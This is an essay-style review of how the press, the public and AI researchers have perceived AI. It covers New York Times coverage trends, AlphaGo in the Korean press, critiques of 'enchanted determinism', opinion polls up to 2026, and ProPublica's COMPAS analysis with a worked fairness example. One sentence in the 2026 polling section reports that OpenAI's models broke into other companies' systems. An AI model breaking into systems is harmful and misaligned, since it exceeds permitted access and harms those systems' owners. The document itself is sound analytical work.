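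### Thirty years of the New York Times

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) collected more than 3 million articles that the New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016. More than 8,000 paragraphs contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, rated each of these paragraphs on five-point scales for how closely it concerned AI and how optimistic it was about AI's future. They also marked which of eight hopes and seven concerns they found in each one, such as better health care or the loss of jobs.

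The workers did not always agree, so Fast and Horvitz had to decide how many of the three had to tick a concern before it counted. They tested the options on one concern, military uses of AI, by checking themselves every paragraph that at least one worker had ticked. With one vote, precision (the share of accepted paragraphs that really expressed the concern) was 0.81. Requiring two votes raised precision to 1.00 but lowered recall (the share of genuine paragraphs accepted) to 0.59, and requiring three lowered it to 0.18. Many of the concerns were rare, so the researchers accepted a single vote rather than lose so many real examples.

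About a fifth of the paragraphs they counted as military were therefore mistakes. Nobody measured the error rate for vaguer concerns such as loss of control, and it may well be higher. The recall of 1.00 for a single vote is also inflated, because they never looked for examples that all three workers had missed.

The share of Times articles that discussed AI reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009, about three years before AlexNet won its contest. Fast and Horvitz call the cause unclear, but note that the rise followed both a revival of neural networks in language and perception and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in California. (Horvitz had co-chaired the panel that met there.) Well before any of the results that people later called superhuman, a 2009 Times article described computer scientists, "impressed and alarmed" by progress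 in AI, debating whether to limit research that might lead people to lose control of their machines.

Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, and both kinds multiplied after 2009. Within the AI coverage, the share of articles mentioning loss of control more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. But Fast and Horvitz found only 231 such mentions in the whole archive, fewer than eight a year on average, so a handful of articles could change the trend considerably. Some of the later articles were reports of the warnings of 2014 and 2015. Fast and Horvitz illustrate growing ethical concern by quoting a 2015 article on what worries "people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking". Such reports add to the count without being separate evidence that people were worried.

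Fast and Horvitz also trained a classifier on the workers' labels, ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned AI, and found a similar rise in talk of losing control. Reddit users read the news too, but the trend was at least not limited to the Times.

None of the fifteen hopes and concerns is about who is accountable for a machine's decision, or whether anyone can explain it. The nearest is "absence of appropriate ethics", which covers machines that lack moral reasoning. Fast and Horvitz knew of the complaint about biased scoring systems, since they cite ProPublica's 2016 investigation of software used in criminal sentencing, but they gave their workers no category for it. Their figures show a growing fear of losing control, but cannot show whether demand for explanation also grew. The figures also end two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

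### Coverage after 2016

Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, continued the count to September 2018 with five American newspapers. They read a sample of 399 articles, choosing more from the years with more coverage. The sample contained 24 articles from 2015, 67 from 2016, 123 from 2017 and 142 from the first eight and a half months of 2018 (calculated from their percentages). Coverage therefore nearly tripled in 2016, the year of the Seoul match, and kept growing. AlphaGo may have contributed much to the increase, but business was the main topic in 2016, as in most years. Over the whole period, 65% of the articles cited someone from a company and 29% cited a scientist.

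Ethics appeared in 8.1% of the sampled articles in 2017 (about 10) and 26.8% in 2018 (about 38). This was the sharpest change in the study, and it came two years after AlphaGo's victory. Chuan and colleagues do not give a cause. They found that most of the articles on ethics only raised a general question about privacy or misuse in the title, the opening or the last paragraph, without discussing it further. Journalists were more specific about misuse and lost jobs than about threats to human existence. The coders' list of risks included built-in bias but, again, not whether people could get an explanation.

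Other counts also show that attention came late and grew quickly. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reports Cornelia Brantner and Florian Saurwein's finding that about 40% of the mentions of AI in their material from 1991 to 2018 came from the final year. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) summarises work by Dennis Nguyen and Erik Hekman, who found an increasingly critical tone in the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo. Such samples can depend heavily on a few people. Ryazanov and colleagues mention a set of 3,098 articles from four American and British outlets, of which the journalist Cade Metz alone wrote more than 200.

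The AI Index (2021), a yearly collection of statistics on AI, searched some 60,000 English-language news sources and 500,000 blogs for 2020. It found 3,047 articles that combined AI with "accountability", "explainability" or other terms such as "privacy", "fairness" and "discrimination". The terms were not counted separately, so an article about privacy alone would count. The largest group, 21% of the total, was about ethics guidelines and frameworks, so by 2020 a good part of this coverage was news of the official response to concerns about AI.

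How worried a newspaper sounds about AI also depends on how negative its coverage is in general. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 8,924 articles about AI published in North America, China, India and the Middle East between January 2022 and September 2024. Piper and Pearman used two language models to classify each article's tone and identify its moral. They estimated that a North American article about AI had a 33.1% chance of being negative, compared with 13 to 15% elsewhere. For North American articles that were not mainly about AI, the figure was 40.8%. North American papers were more negative than the others on most subjects, but somewhat less negative about AI than about other topics. North American articles were also more likely to have a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0 when Piper and Pearman controlled for tone.

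Their articles date from the ChatGPT years, so they can't show what happened in 2016. The comparison is still a reason to be cautious about the older counts. Fast and Horvitz had no comparable figures for fears about other technologies, so some of the rise they found could reflect a change in how the Times wrote about technology in general.

### AlphaGo in the Korean press

If any superhuman result led directly to public concern about accountability, it most likely did so in South Korea in 2016. Lee Sedol was a national figure, his match against AlphaGo took place in Seoul, and Koreans soon called its effect the "AlphaGo shock". *Analysis of Subject Category on Artificial Intelligence Discourse in Newspaper Articles* (Lee, 2017) covers 525 articles published between January 2016 and June 2017 in the conservative Chosun Ilbo and the progressive Hankyoreh. It identifies 1,210 separate messages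 in the articles and sorts them by subject. Of these, 305 were about uses of AI in areas such as medicine, finance and cars, 200 were about AlphaGo itself, 180 were about particular companies' plans, and 33 were about the harmful side effects of AI.

In a few of those 33 articles, Korean writers connect the match to accountability and transparency, but because of AlphaGo's blunder after move 78 rather than its strong play. They treat the blunder as an example of what an AI system does in a situation it has not learned, and add that a similar error in a weapon, a medical diagnosis or a driverless car would be very dangerous. Their remedies include opening algorithms and data to review by the public, not only by the companies and experts who design them. In a separate section on policy, the first task Lee lists is to settle who is responsible when AI causes an accident.

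Most of the response took another direction. Lee reports that the Korean government used the public excitement to promote an AI industry, with a plan to invest 1 trillion won over five years, and that critics complained that Korea lagged behind other countries. In *"Alphago Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society*, Maeng (2018) argues that "AlphaGo shock" and "Fourth Industrial Revolution" were both vague enough for people with different aims to use them to support plans they already had. The World Economic Forum had brought the second phrase into wide use just before the match.

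Chinese newspapers were more inclined than American ones to present AlphaGo as no threat. In *Deep new*, Bory (2019) found that IBM and the broadcasters had presented Deep Blue in 1997 as an obscure, humanlike opponent, while DeepMind and the media presented AlphaGo as transparent, unlike a human, and a partner people could learn from. This is nearly the reverse of the technical truth, since only Deep Blue worked with terms that people could name. Whether the public thought a machine was opaque depended a good deal on how its makers presented it.

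### Enchanted determinism

In *Enchanted Determinism* (2020), Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford (who also co-wrote the 2016 *Nature* article on AI already in use) give a much less favorable account of the same publicity. They start from the sociologist Max Weber's view that modern people no longer believe in mysterious forces and think they could in principle master everything by calculation. Deep learning consists entirely of calculation, yet its own experts cannot fully explain why it works so well. These experts therefore describe it in the language of magic while also claiming that it is more accurate than people.

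Campolo and Crawford call this combination of accuracy and mystery "enchanted determinism." A hospital or a court can justify adopting a system because it is accurate, while its makers can cite its mystery to explain why they cannot account for it. When something goes wrong, they can ask "how could we have known?" This way of talking is most effective when a system succeeds by the measure its makers chose, unlike ordinary marketing hype, which covers up a product's failures. Campolo and Crawford worry most about systems that classify people.

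One of their two main cases is Go. They quote Cade Metz, who covered move 37 for Wired, called it beautiful and wrote of the "rather mysterious talents" of modern AI. They also quote Hassabis, who compared AlphaZero's chess to an alien's. In their view, this language turned a large and expensive statistical computation into an object of wonder and made it harder to criticise.

Campolo and Crawford's account of AlphaGo is wrong in places. They write that the program analysed "every possible move", which no computer could do in Go. Calling move 37 optimisation is accurate but does not tell a Go player why the move was good. The players who said they were baffled were fairly describing what they understood at the time. The match also harmed nobody, so it is hard to find anyone who escaped responsibility. Go matters to the argument only if admiration for AlphaGo carries over to systems that judge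 people. Campolo and Crawford suggest that it does, but they do not show a buyer or an official who trusted another product because AlphaGo had impressed them.

Their second case is a 2018 paper in which Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University claimed in the title that deep neural networks were more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation from faces. They took photographs from an American dating site whose users had stated their orientation, and paid online workers to check the pictures and remove everyone who was not white. A ready-made network converted each face into 4,096 numbers, and logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, used those numbers to predict orientation. The predictions were right 81% of the time for men and 71% for women. Online workers who judged the same kind of pictures were right 61% and 54% of the time.

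Wang and Kosinski could not say what in the faces produced these scores. They concluded that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive, and suggested that hormones before birth might be the cause, since their results were "consistent" with that theory. Campolo and Crawford object that accuracy has taken the place of a causal explanation here. Their objection is sound, because people choose their own dating photographs, and a network might pick up on how they present themselves just as easily as on the shape of their faces. Telling these two possibilities apart would require some account of what the model used.

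The "superhuman" score is also weaker than it looks, and not only because the paper's human baseline was anonymous online workers. Suppose the 81% held equally for gay and straight men, and someone ran the system on 1,000 men, 50 of whom were gay. It would label about 40 of the gay men correctly and about 180 straight men wrongly, so more than four in five of the men it labeled gay would be straight. In a country where homosexuality is a crime, being labeled gay could be dangerous whether or not the label was correct.

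The case is weak evidence that mystery works as an excuse. Wang and Kosinski instead defended their study by saying that governments and companies seemed to be using such tools already and that the public needed a warning. The unexplained result also kept the discussion going, because it gave critics, including Campolo and Crawford, their main argument against the study.

### Mystery as a complaint

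Many people who have called deep learning mysterious meant it as a complaint. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted a prize at the field's main conference for a paper he had co-written ten years earlier. In his speech he said that machine learning had become alchemy, meaning that researchers often got their models to work by trial and error, without knowing why they worked. He granted that alchemists had made useful discoveries, but he thought that systems involved in health care and public debate should rest on knowledge that others could verify. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, objected that engineers have often been ahead of theory, and that people built steam engines before they understood thermodynamics.

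The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had already compared AI to alchemy in the 1960s, arguing that early successes were hiding deep problems. Chauvet (2018), in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, finds that criticism of this kind follows impressive results about every thirty years, and that the latest round, after AlphaGo, AlphaZero and other programs, usually raises questions of interpretability. This is some of the better evidence that superhuman results led to a demand for explanation, but the demand came from scientists, who wanted to know whether a model's abilities would transfer to new tasks and whether they could infer causes from its results. A theory that satisfied Rahimi would explain why training works in general, but not why a bank had refused a particular applicant a loan.

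Campolo and Crawford treat researchers' admissions of ignorance as part of the enchantment, which seems unfair. Two of the papers they quote, both from 2017, open by saying that theoretical understanding of neural networks is lacking or limited. Both are theory papers, and they point out the gap to justify trying to fill it. Stuart Russell, whom they quote as calling deep learning's success "still a kind of magic", had spent years asking for more research on keeping AI under control.

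Campolo and Crawford acknowledge that the mystery has produced a counter-movement. They praise the new research on fairness, accountability and transparency and call the efforts to make networks interpretable ingenious, but they doubt that these will be enough. Post-hoc explanations may come only after the harm, the features that matter most to a network may mean nothing to a person, as adversarial examples suggest, and an explanation that helps an engineer may be useless to the person the system has judged. They are also wary of the idea that accuracy and explanation trade off against each other, because anyone who accepts it will treat a request for reasons as a request for worse decisions and see opacity as necessary to a good system rather than as a fault.

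Inexplicability could plausibly become an excuse in this way, more so than through awe at a game of Go. But the article gives no example, such as a court or regulator that let a company off because nobody could explain its product. In *Smoke & Mirrors*, Thomasen and Kellen (2025) take the critique further, describing claims of magic as a strategy for avoiding legal and moral responsibility and making the violence a technology causes look inevitable. They connect this strategy with colonial history, in which accusations of magic were used to justify the repression of whole peoples. Showing that companies use such a strategy requires evidence of what they intended, which is harder to get than evidence of how they talk.

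Whether "nobody can explain it" works as an excuse probably depends on who hears it. Go fans had neither the power nor the wish to penalise DeepMind. A borrower may want to object but be unable to make the bank reply. A regulator can treat the same excuse as a reason to forbid the system.

People may also stop mentioning the machine at all, a possibility that Campolo and Crawford do not consider. *When AI Becomes Routine* (Kwak, 2026) examines about 1,900 hours of Korean Go commentary on YouTube from 2016 to 2025, when AI programs stronger than any professional became standard tools for commentators. In a check of 54 television broadcasts from 2021 onwards, a graph of the AI's estimate of each player's chances was on screen about 98% of the time. Yet only 2.63% of the commentators' sentences referred to the AI or its figures. Commentators kept talking about winning chances and point gaps,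 but named the AI as the source less and less often.

Kwak argues that viewers can more easily question a judgement when someone tells them that a machine made it. Kwak acknowledges that commentators may leave this out simply because broadcasters don't usually describe what everyone can see. The omission does little harm in Go because the programs are so reliable. A loan officer who reads out a risk score without mentioning the software behind it leaves the applicant worse off than a Go viewer, who can at least see the graph.

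## Surveys of the public and of AI researchers

Since 2016, pollsters have asked large samples of the public about AI, as well as the researchers who build it. Unease about AI in general does not always go together with objections to particular uses or support for regulation. In the 2010s the public was divided about AI in general, mostly opposed to software that rates individuals, such as job applicants, and strongly in favour of rules. Few pollsters asked whether people wanted explanations. When people gave their own reasons for objecting to software that rates individuals, the lack of an explanation was not among the main ones.

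### General attitudes in the 2010s

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, commissioned one of the first British surveys of public opinion on machine learning. Interviewers from the polling company Ipsos MORI visited 978 people at home across the United Kingdom between 22 January and 8 February 2016, finishing a month before AlphaGo's match in Seoul. Ipsos MORI's *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017) reported that as many people thought the benefits of machine learning outweighed the risks as thought the opposite, while 36% thought the two balanced. Many of these opinions must have been new. Only 9% of people had heard the term "machine learning", according to Robohub's *Machine learning requires careful stewardship says Royal Society*, although most knew of at least one use of it.

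Ipsos MORI then held weekend-long discussions in Birmingham and London and evening groups in Oxford and Huddersfield. The participants feared that the technology might harm them, replace them, restrict them or make their dealings with others impersonal. They generally did not care how it worked, but wanted to know who was behind a particular use, who would benefit, and whether a machine was needed at all. In *People and machines*, a talk for machine-learning researchers, the Royal Society summarised the public's questions similarly: why people use the technology, for what purpose, and who gains or loses. A bank, for example, could answer all of these questions without knowing how its model reached its decisions.

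The European Commission's *Attitudes towards the impact of digitisation and automation on daily life* (2017), a Eurobarometer survey published after AlphaGo's victory, found that Europeans saw digital technology and automation mainly as an opportunity, with no sign of alarm. Better-informed people tended to be more positive. Europeans still wanted public policy to deal with the effects on jobs, privacy and health. Kelley, Moessner and colleagues (2020) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries and found the mixture of feelings listed in their title, *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*.

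### Decisions about individuals

People were much more decided about software that rates people. For Pew Research Center's *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* (2018), pollsters surveyed American adults between 29 May and 11 June 2018. The sample was 4,594 people and the margin of error 2.4 percentage points, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Public attitudes toward algorithms shaped by privacy concerns, desire for ‘human element’* noted. Pew described four uses of software and asked whether each was acceptable. Becker's Hospital Review gave the shares who found them unacceptable:

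- 68% for a personal finance score built from consumer data
- 67% for automated analysis of videos of job interviews
- 57% for automatic screening of résumés
- 56% for risk scores for people up for parole

Pew also asked people to give their reasons in their own words. The four main objections were that the software invaded privacy, was unfair, removed the human element, or could not capture how complicated people are. The lack of an explanation was not among them. Privacy was the most common objection to the finance score, though only 26% of those who rejected the score mentioned it. Some people who called the software unfair may have meant that they could not challenge it, but even a perfect explanation would not answer the other objections. Critics of the parole scores, for instance, complained that the software ignored the individual and a person's ability to change, and telling a prisoner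 that people with similar records often reoffend would confirm that complaint.

Doubts about accuracy explain only part of the opposition. Pew Research Center's *Concerns over criminal risk scores focus on lack of individual focus* (2018) reported that 54% of Americans thought the finance score would be effective and 68% found it unacceptable, so at least 22% must have held both views. Unlike in Go, a good record did not settle the matter for these people. Pew Research Center (2018) also found that 58% thought computer programs would always reflect some human bias, while 40% thought designers could avoid it.

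For *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling company YouGov from 6 to 14 June 2018. Each person read about five problems, drawn at random from 13, and rated how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage each one over the next ten years, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). The descriptions of AI in hiring, criminal justice and medical diagnosis all warned that users might not understand "why it reaches certain decisions in specific cases".

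On average, people rated all 13 problems between 2 and 3, so they clearly thought these uses needed managing. But the descriptions of hiring and criminal justice also warned of discrimination, and the one of diagnosis also warned of mistakes. Someone who cared only about discrimination and someone who cared only about reasons would have given the same answer. Americans also expected bias in criminal justice to affect fewer people than most of the other problems. They put data privacy, cyber attacks, surveillance and online manipulation highest, all of which the news had covered widely, as Zhang and Dafoe note. (Later experiments that made people choose between accuracy and explanation separate the two more cleanly.)

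### Wishes for regulation

Zhang and Dafoe also found that 82% of Americans agreed that AI, robots or both "require careful management". They took the statement from the 2017 Eurobarometer, and the American result was comparable to the European ones. Eurobarometer put the statement to Europeans again in April and May 2024 for *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), and 84% agreed. Few questions have been asked in both the AlphaGo years and the ChatGPT years. The comparison is imperfect because the later questionnaire was about work, so respondents may have had their employer in mind.

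The European Commission's *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025) described the 84% who agreed that AI needs careful management as wanting it "to protect privacy and ensure transparency in the workplace". That goes further than the statement itself, which is hard to dispute and does not specify who should manage AI or how. The same survey has better evidence on transparency. Eurobarometer reported that, when asked about rules for digital technology at work, 75% of Europeans supported transparency in how employers use it to manage staff, 74% supported a ban on fully automated decisions, and 82% supported protecting workers' privacy. The survey did not present drawbacks to any of these rules, such as slower hiring or less accurate choices.

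Americans in 2018 wanted AI to be managed but had little confidence in the institutions that might do it. 26% had at least a fair amount of confidence in the federal government to manage it, and 41% had that much confidence in technology companies. Zhang and Dafoe cite another survey from that year, in which half of Americans did not know or would not say who should decide how AI systems are designed and used.

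### The public in 2026

In September 2026, after prominent people in the industry warned about AI, several American pollsters asked about human extinction. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Two weeks earlier, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that this would happen. The two figures measure different things, because a person can be concerned about a disaster that "could potentially" happen while thinking it very unlikely.

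None of the 2010s surveys described above asked about survival in these words, so the 73% cannot be used to measure how much worry has grown since AlphaGo. YouGov has repeated one question over a shorter period, and its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. AI improved just as much for both groups, so something else, perhaps politics or the news people follow, must explain why only liberals became more worried.

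YouGov's poll for *The Economist* of 18–21 September showed the same political divide. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in Britain too.

When Quinnipiac asked again in September about AI's effects on daily life, 53% of Americans expected more harm than good and 34% expected the reverse, much the same as in March. Between the two polls, OpenAI's models had broken into other companies' systems and more than a thousand AI workers had signed "Pacing the Frontier", but neither event seems to have changed what most people expected of AI in their own lives.

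Quinnipiac also found that 52% of people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. More than half of the public therefore sees people, who can be held accountable, as the main danger.

In a Johns Hopkins University survey in June 2026, more than 70% of respondents wanted a right to deal with a human in medical, legal, educational and government settings. This fits the dislike of losing the human element that Pew recorded in 2018, although the two surveys asked different questions. A right to deal with a human is different from a right to an explanation, since an official could read out a computer's decision without knowing the reasons for it, and a machine might explain a decision well in writing without any human involved.

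Support for regulation was stronger than any of these worries. In Quinnipiac's poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The second question is more informative than the one about careful management because it includes a possible drawback and specifies independent standards, though it doesn't cover what should happen to a company that fails to meet them. Only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies.

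People's answers about the speed of AI development depended on the options they were given. Quinnipiac offered four, and 47% wanted companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported that Americans preferred slowing AI development to stopping it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults, conducted between 24 and 28 September with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In it, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Democrats and Republicans agreed more closely on human control of AI, which eight in ten adults wanted the government to make a priority.

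### What AI researchers expected

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues began surveying AI researchers seven weeks after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and published the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They wrote to 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences and received 352 responses between 3 May and 28 June 2016. They asked mostly for forecasts, including when a machine would be able to explain its moves in any computer game that machines could play well, in a way that "feels concise and complete to a layman".

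The 38 researchers who received this question gave a median of 10.2 years, or around the summer of 2026. Others expected AI to beat the best players of the video game StarCraft 2 in six years. Researchers therefore expected machines to keep winning at games before they could explain how they won. The test doesn't measure whether an explanation is faithful, so a program that made up a plausible story about move 37 would pass.

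Seven years later, the same series of surveys included a stricter question. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. They asked 912 of them how likely it was that users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to "know the true reasons for systems making a particular choice", meaning that the AI "correctly explains its internal decision-making process" in a way people can understand. This question does cover faithfulness. The median answer was "unlikely", meaning a 10 to 40% chance, and only 20% of respondents thought the chances were better than even.

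They were somewhat more hopeful about 2043, when they gave about even odds that at least some leading systems could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. It is easier for "some" systems to meet this standard than for "typical" ones, so the wording may account for part of the improvement. Most also thought it likely that AI in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve its goals (82%) and often surprise people (69%).

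Researchers who doubt that users will know a system's reasons may not be very concerned about it. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 researchers how much concern 11 possible developments deserved. The researchers most often chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for false information (86%) and the manipulation of public opinion (79%). Biased systems that worsen injustice were on the list, but not among the top five.

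The share of surveyed AI researchers who thought society should give safety work higher priority rose from 48% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. The two surveys used nearly the same definition of safety work, and its examples included making machine learning easier for people to interpret. Most of the increase came before a similar survey in 2022, but it can't be credited to a single event over a period as long as six years.

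AI researchers' forecasts suggest that superhuman play at chess and Go after 2016 did not persuade them that machines would soon surpass people at everything. Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey, although AlphaZero and many other results had appeared in between. In the 2023 survey, after ChatGPT's release, the date was 2047. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) covers 296 researchers surveyed in 2019. Among those who had also answered in 2016, the date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076.

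These surveys cannot show how AlphaGo affected researchers' forecasts, because even the first came after the match. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups of experts earlier, in 2012 and 2013, but asked about machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. That is a much lower standard than the later surveys' standard of doing everything better than people, so the forecast dates are not comparable.

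### Where researchers and the public differ

The best comparison of researchers and the public is in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021). In September and October 2019, the team asked 524 machine-learning researchers to rate the same 13 problems that the American public had rated in 2018. Both groups put data privacy, mass surveillance and the safety of driverless cars in their top five. Neither group was consistently more worried about unfair decisions, since researchers rated bias in criminal justice as slightly more important than the public did, and bias in hiring as less important.

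People with technical knowledge differed in how concerned they were about AI. In the 2018 survey, Americans with degrees in computer science or engineering rated all the problems as less important than other people did. The AI researchers surveyed in 2019, however, gave most of them about 2.5 out of 3, close to the public's ratings. Perhaps people who publish research on AI see more of its faults than people who have only studied computing.

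The groups disagreed more about whom to trust. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) shows that American experts and adults also disagree about AI's benefits over the next 20 years.

| Question | Researchers or experts | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of managing US–China competition over AI, 0–3 (Zhang and colleagues) | 1.77 | 2.52 |
| Trust in the United Nations on AI, 0–3 (Zhang and colleagues) | 1.74 | 1.06 |
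| Trust in the US military on AI, 0–3 (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.73 | 1.56 |
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on medical care (Stanford HAI) | 84% | 44% |
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on school education (Stanford HAI) | 61% | 24% |

In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 55% of AI researchers believed that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Yet most researchers also wanted more safety research, and most of the public in 2026 wanted independent standards. Both are forms of caution, but standards would let outsiders judge AI researchers, while more safety research would give those researchers work to do. Researchers had some reservations about outside inspection in 2019, when 84% thought that authors must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% thought the same of the trained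 model, which outsiders would need to test.

*Delphi* studies, which question a chosen panel over several rounds, have surveyed a separate group, experts on AI's risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 163 of the 272 experts listed lack of transparency or interpretability as an area of their expertise, so the problem now has many specialists. Only nine worked for a leading AI company. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a similar study of European policy, several experts said that AI's effects on society in the near and medium term worried them more than any threat to human existence. Crawford and Calo had made the same complaint about priorities nine years earlier.

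### Wording, response rates and AlphaGo

Small changes in wording can substantially change the answers, even among experts. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked one group of researchers how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. Another group, asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more probable. Similarly, researchers forecast the automation of all human *occupations* for 2116, nearly 70 years after the date they gave for machines being able to do all *tasks* better than people.

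Zhang and Dafoe's questions probably raised concern in another way. Before people rated a problem, they read a short account of what could go wrong, often including the words "some worry". High ratings are likely after such an introduction, and they are weak evidence of how often people thought of the problem unprompted.

Low response rates also weaken the researcher surveys. Only 21% of those invited answered in 2016, 17% in 2019 and 15% in 2023. If 70% of the 15% who answered in 2023 wanted more safety research, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 10.5%, if everyone who didn't answer disagreed, to 95.5%, if they all agreed. Both extremes are very unlikely, but researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it. Müller and Bostrom had told the experts they invited that the results would reflect researchers' views only if nearly everyone answered.

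Grace and colleagues tried to reduce this bias in 2016 by leaving the subject out of their invitation. They also compared respondents with nonrespondents, though such a comparison cannot show what the nonrespondents thought. They called the differences small, but respondents averaged 2,741 citations, against 4,528 for nonrespondents, and had spent fewer years in the field.

None of these pollsters set out to measure the effect of a result such as AlphaGo's victory. Ipsos MORI's interviews would have made a good baseline, but detecting a change would have required asking the same questions again in April 2016, and other news might still have caused the change. Random assignment would have dealt with that problem, and Zhang and Dafoe unintentionally came close to it. Before asking for opinions, they showed each person five uses of AI drawn at random from a list of 14 that included "play computer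 games". But that phrase hardly conveys what happened in Seoul, and they did not analyse the effect of showing it.

Pollsters still tend to ask about superhuman ability and accountability separately. On 21 November 2026, YouGov asked Americans whether AI would solve math problems that the best human mathematicians can't (*Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems*, 2026). To test whether such feats lead people to demand explanations, a pollster could describe one to a random half of the sample and then ask everyone whether a bank should have to give reasons for refusing a loan.

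## Investigations of automated decisions that harmed people

Between 2015 and 2018, journalists, courts and university researchers examined several automated systems that had rated or labelled people badly. Writers on explainable AI have cited these cases ever since. The systems challenged in court were secret scoring formulas. Of all the systems examined, only those that processed images used deep learning.

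### COMPAS and its errors by race

*Machine Bias*, an investigation that the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published in May 2016, describes COMPAS, a scoring system that Northpointe sold to American courts and prisons. COMPAS rates a defendant's risk of committing another crime from 1 to 10, using 137 questions that the defendant answers or staff fill in from criminal records. Northpointe told the reporters that the formula included factors such as education and employment, but kept the calculations secret.

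ProPublica's reporters could still compare COMPAS scores with what people did afterwards. They chose Broward County in Florida, partly because the state has strong open-records laws, and obtained the scores of all 18,610 people rated there in 2013 and 2014. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the team kept the people scored before trial, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and counted anyone charged with a new crime within two years as a reoffender. The main comparison covered 7,214 people and treated a score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

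COMPAS's mistakes tended to count against Black defendants and in favour of white ones. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it rated 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white ones as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 48% of the white defendants and 28% of the Black ones as low risk.

Northpointe replied that its scores were equally well calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same rating were about equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. ProPublica's own figures largely support this. Among defendants rated higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants went on to reoffend.

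Both sides could be right because the two groups had different base rates, the share of each group that reoffended. Suppose a simpler system has only two ratings. In every group, 60% of the people it rates higher risk reoffend, and so do 30% of the people it rates low risk. It then rates 1,000 people in each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk | 700 | 300 |
| Of these, reoffend (60%) | 420 | 180 |
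| Rated low risk | 300 | 700 |
| Of these, reoffend (30%) | 90 | 210 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly rated higher risk | 280 of 490 (57%) | 120 of 610 (20%) |
| Reoffenders wrongly rated low risk | 90 of 510 (18%) | 210 of 390 (54%) |

A rating corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both groups, but people in group A who will not reoffend are almost three times as likely to be rated higher-risk as those in the other group. This is because 40% of the people rated higher-risk in each group will not reoffend, and a much larger share of group A gets that rating.

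The general relation takes only a few steps. Let *p* be the base rate, PPV the share of higher-risk people who reoffend, FNR the share of reoffenders rated low risk, and FPR the share of non-reoffenders rated higher risk. Out of *N* people, the system correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) reoffenders. For each of them it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people who do not reoffend. Dividing by the number of non-reoffenders, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives

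$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

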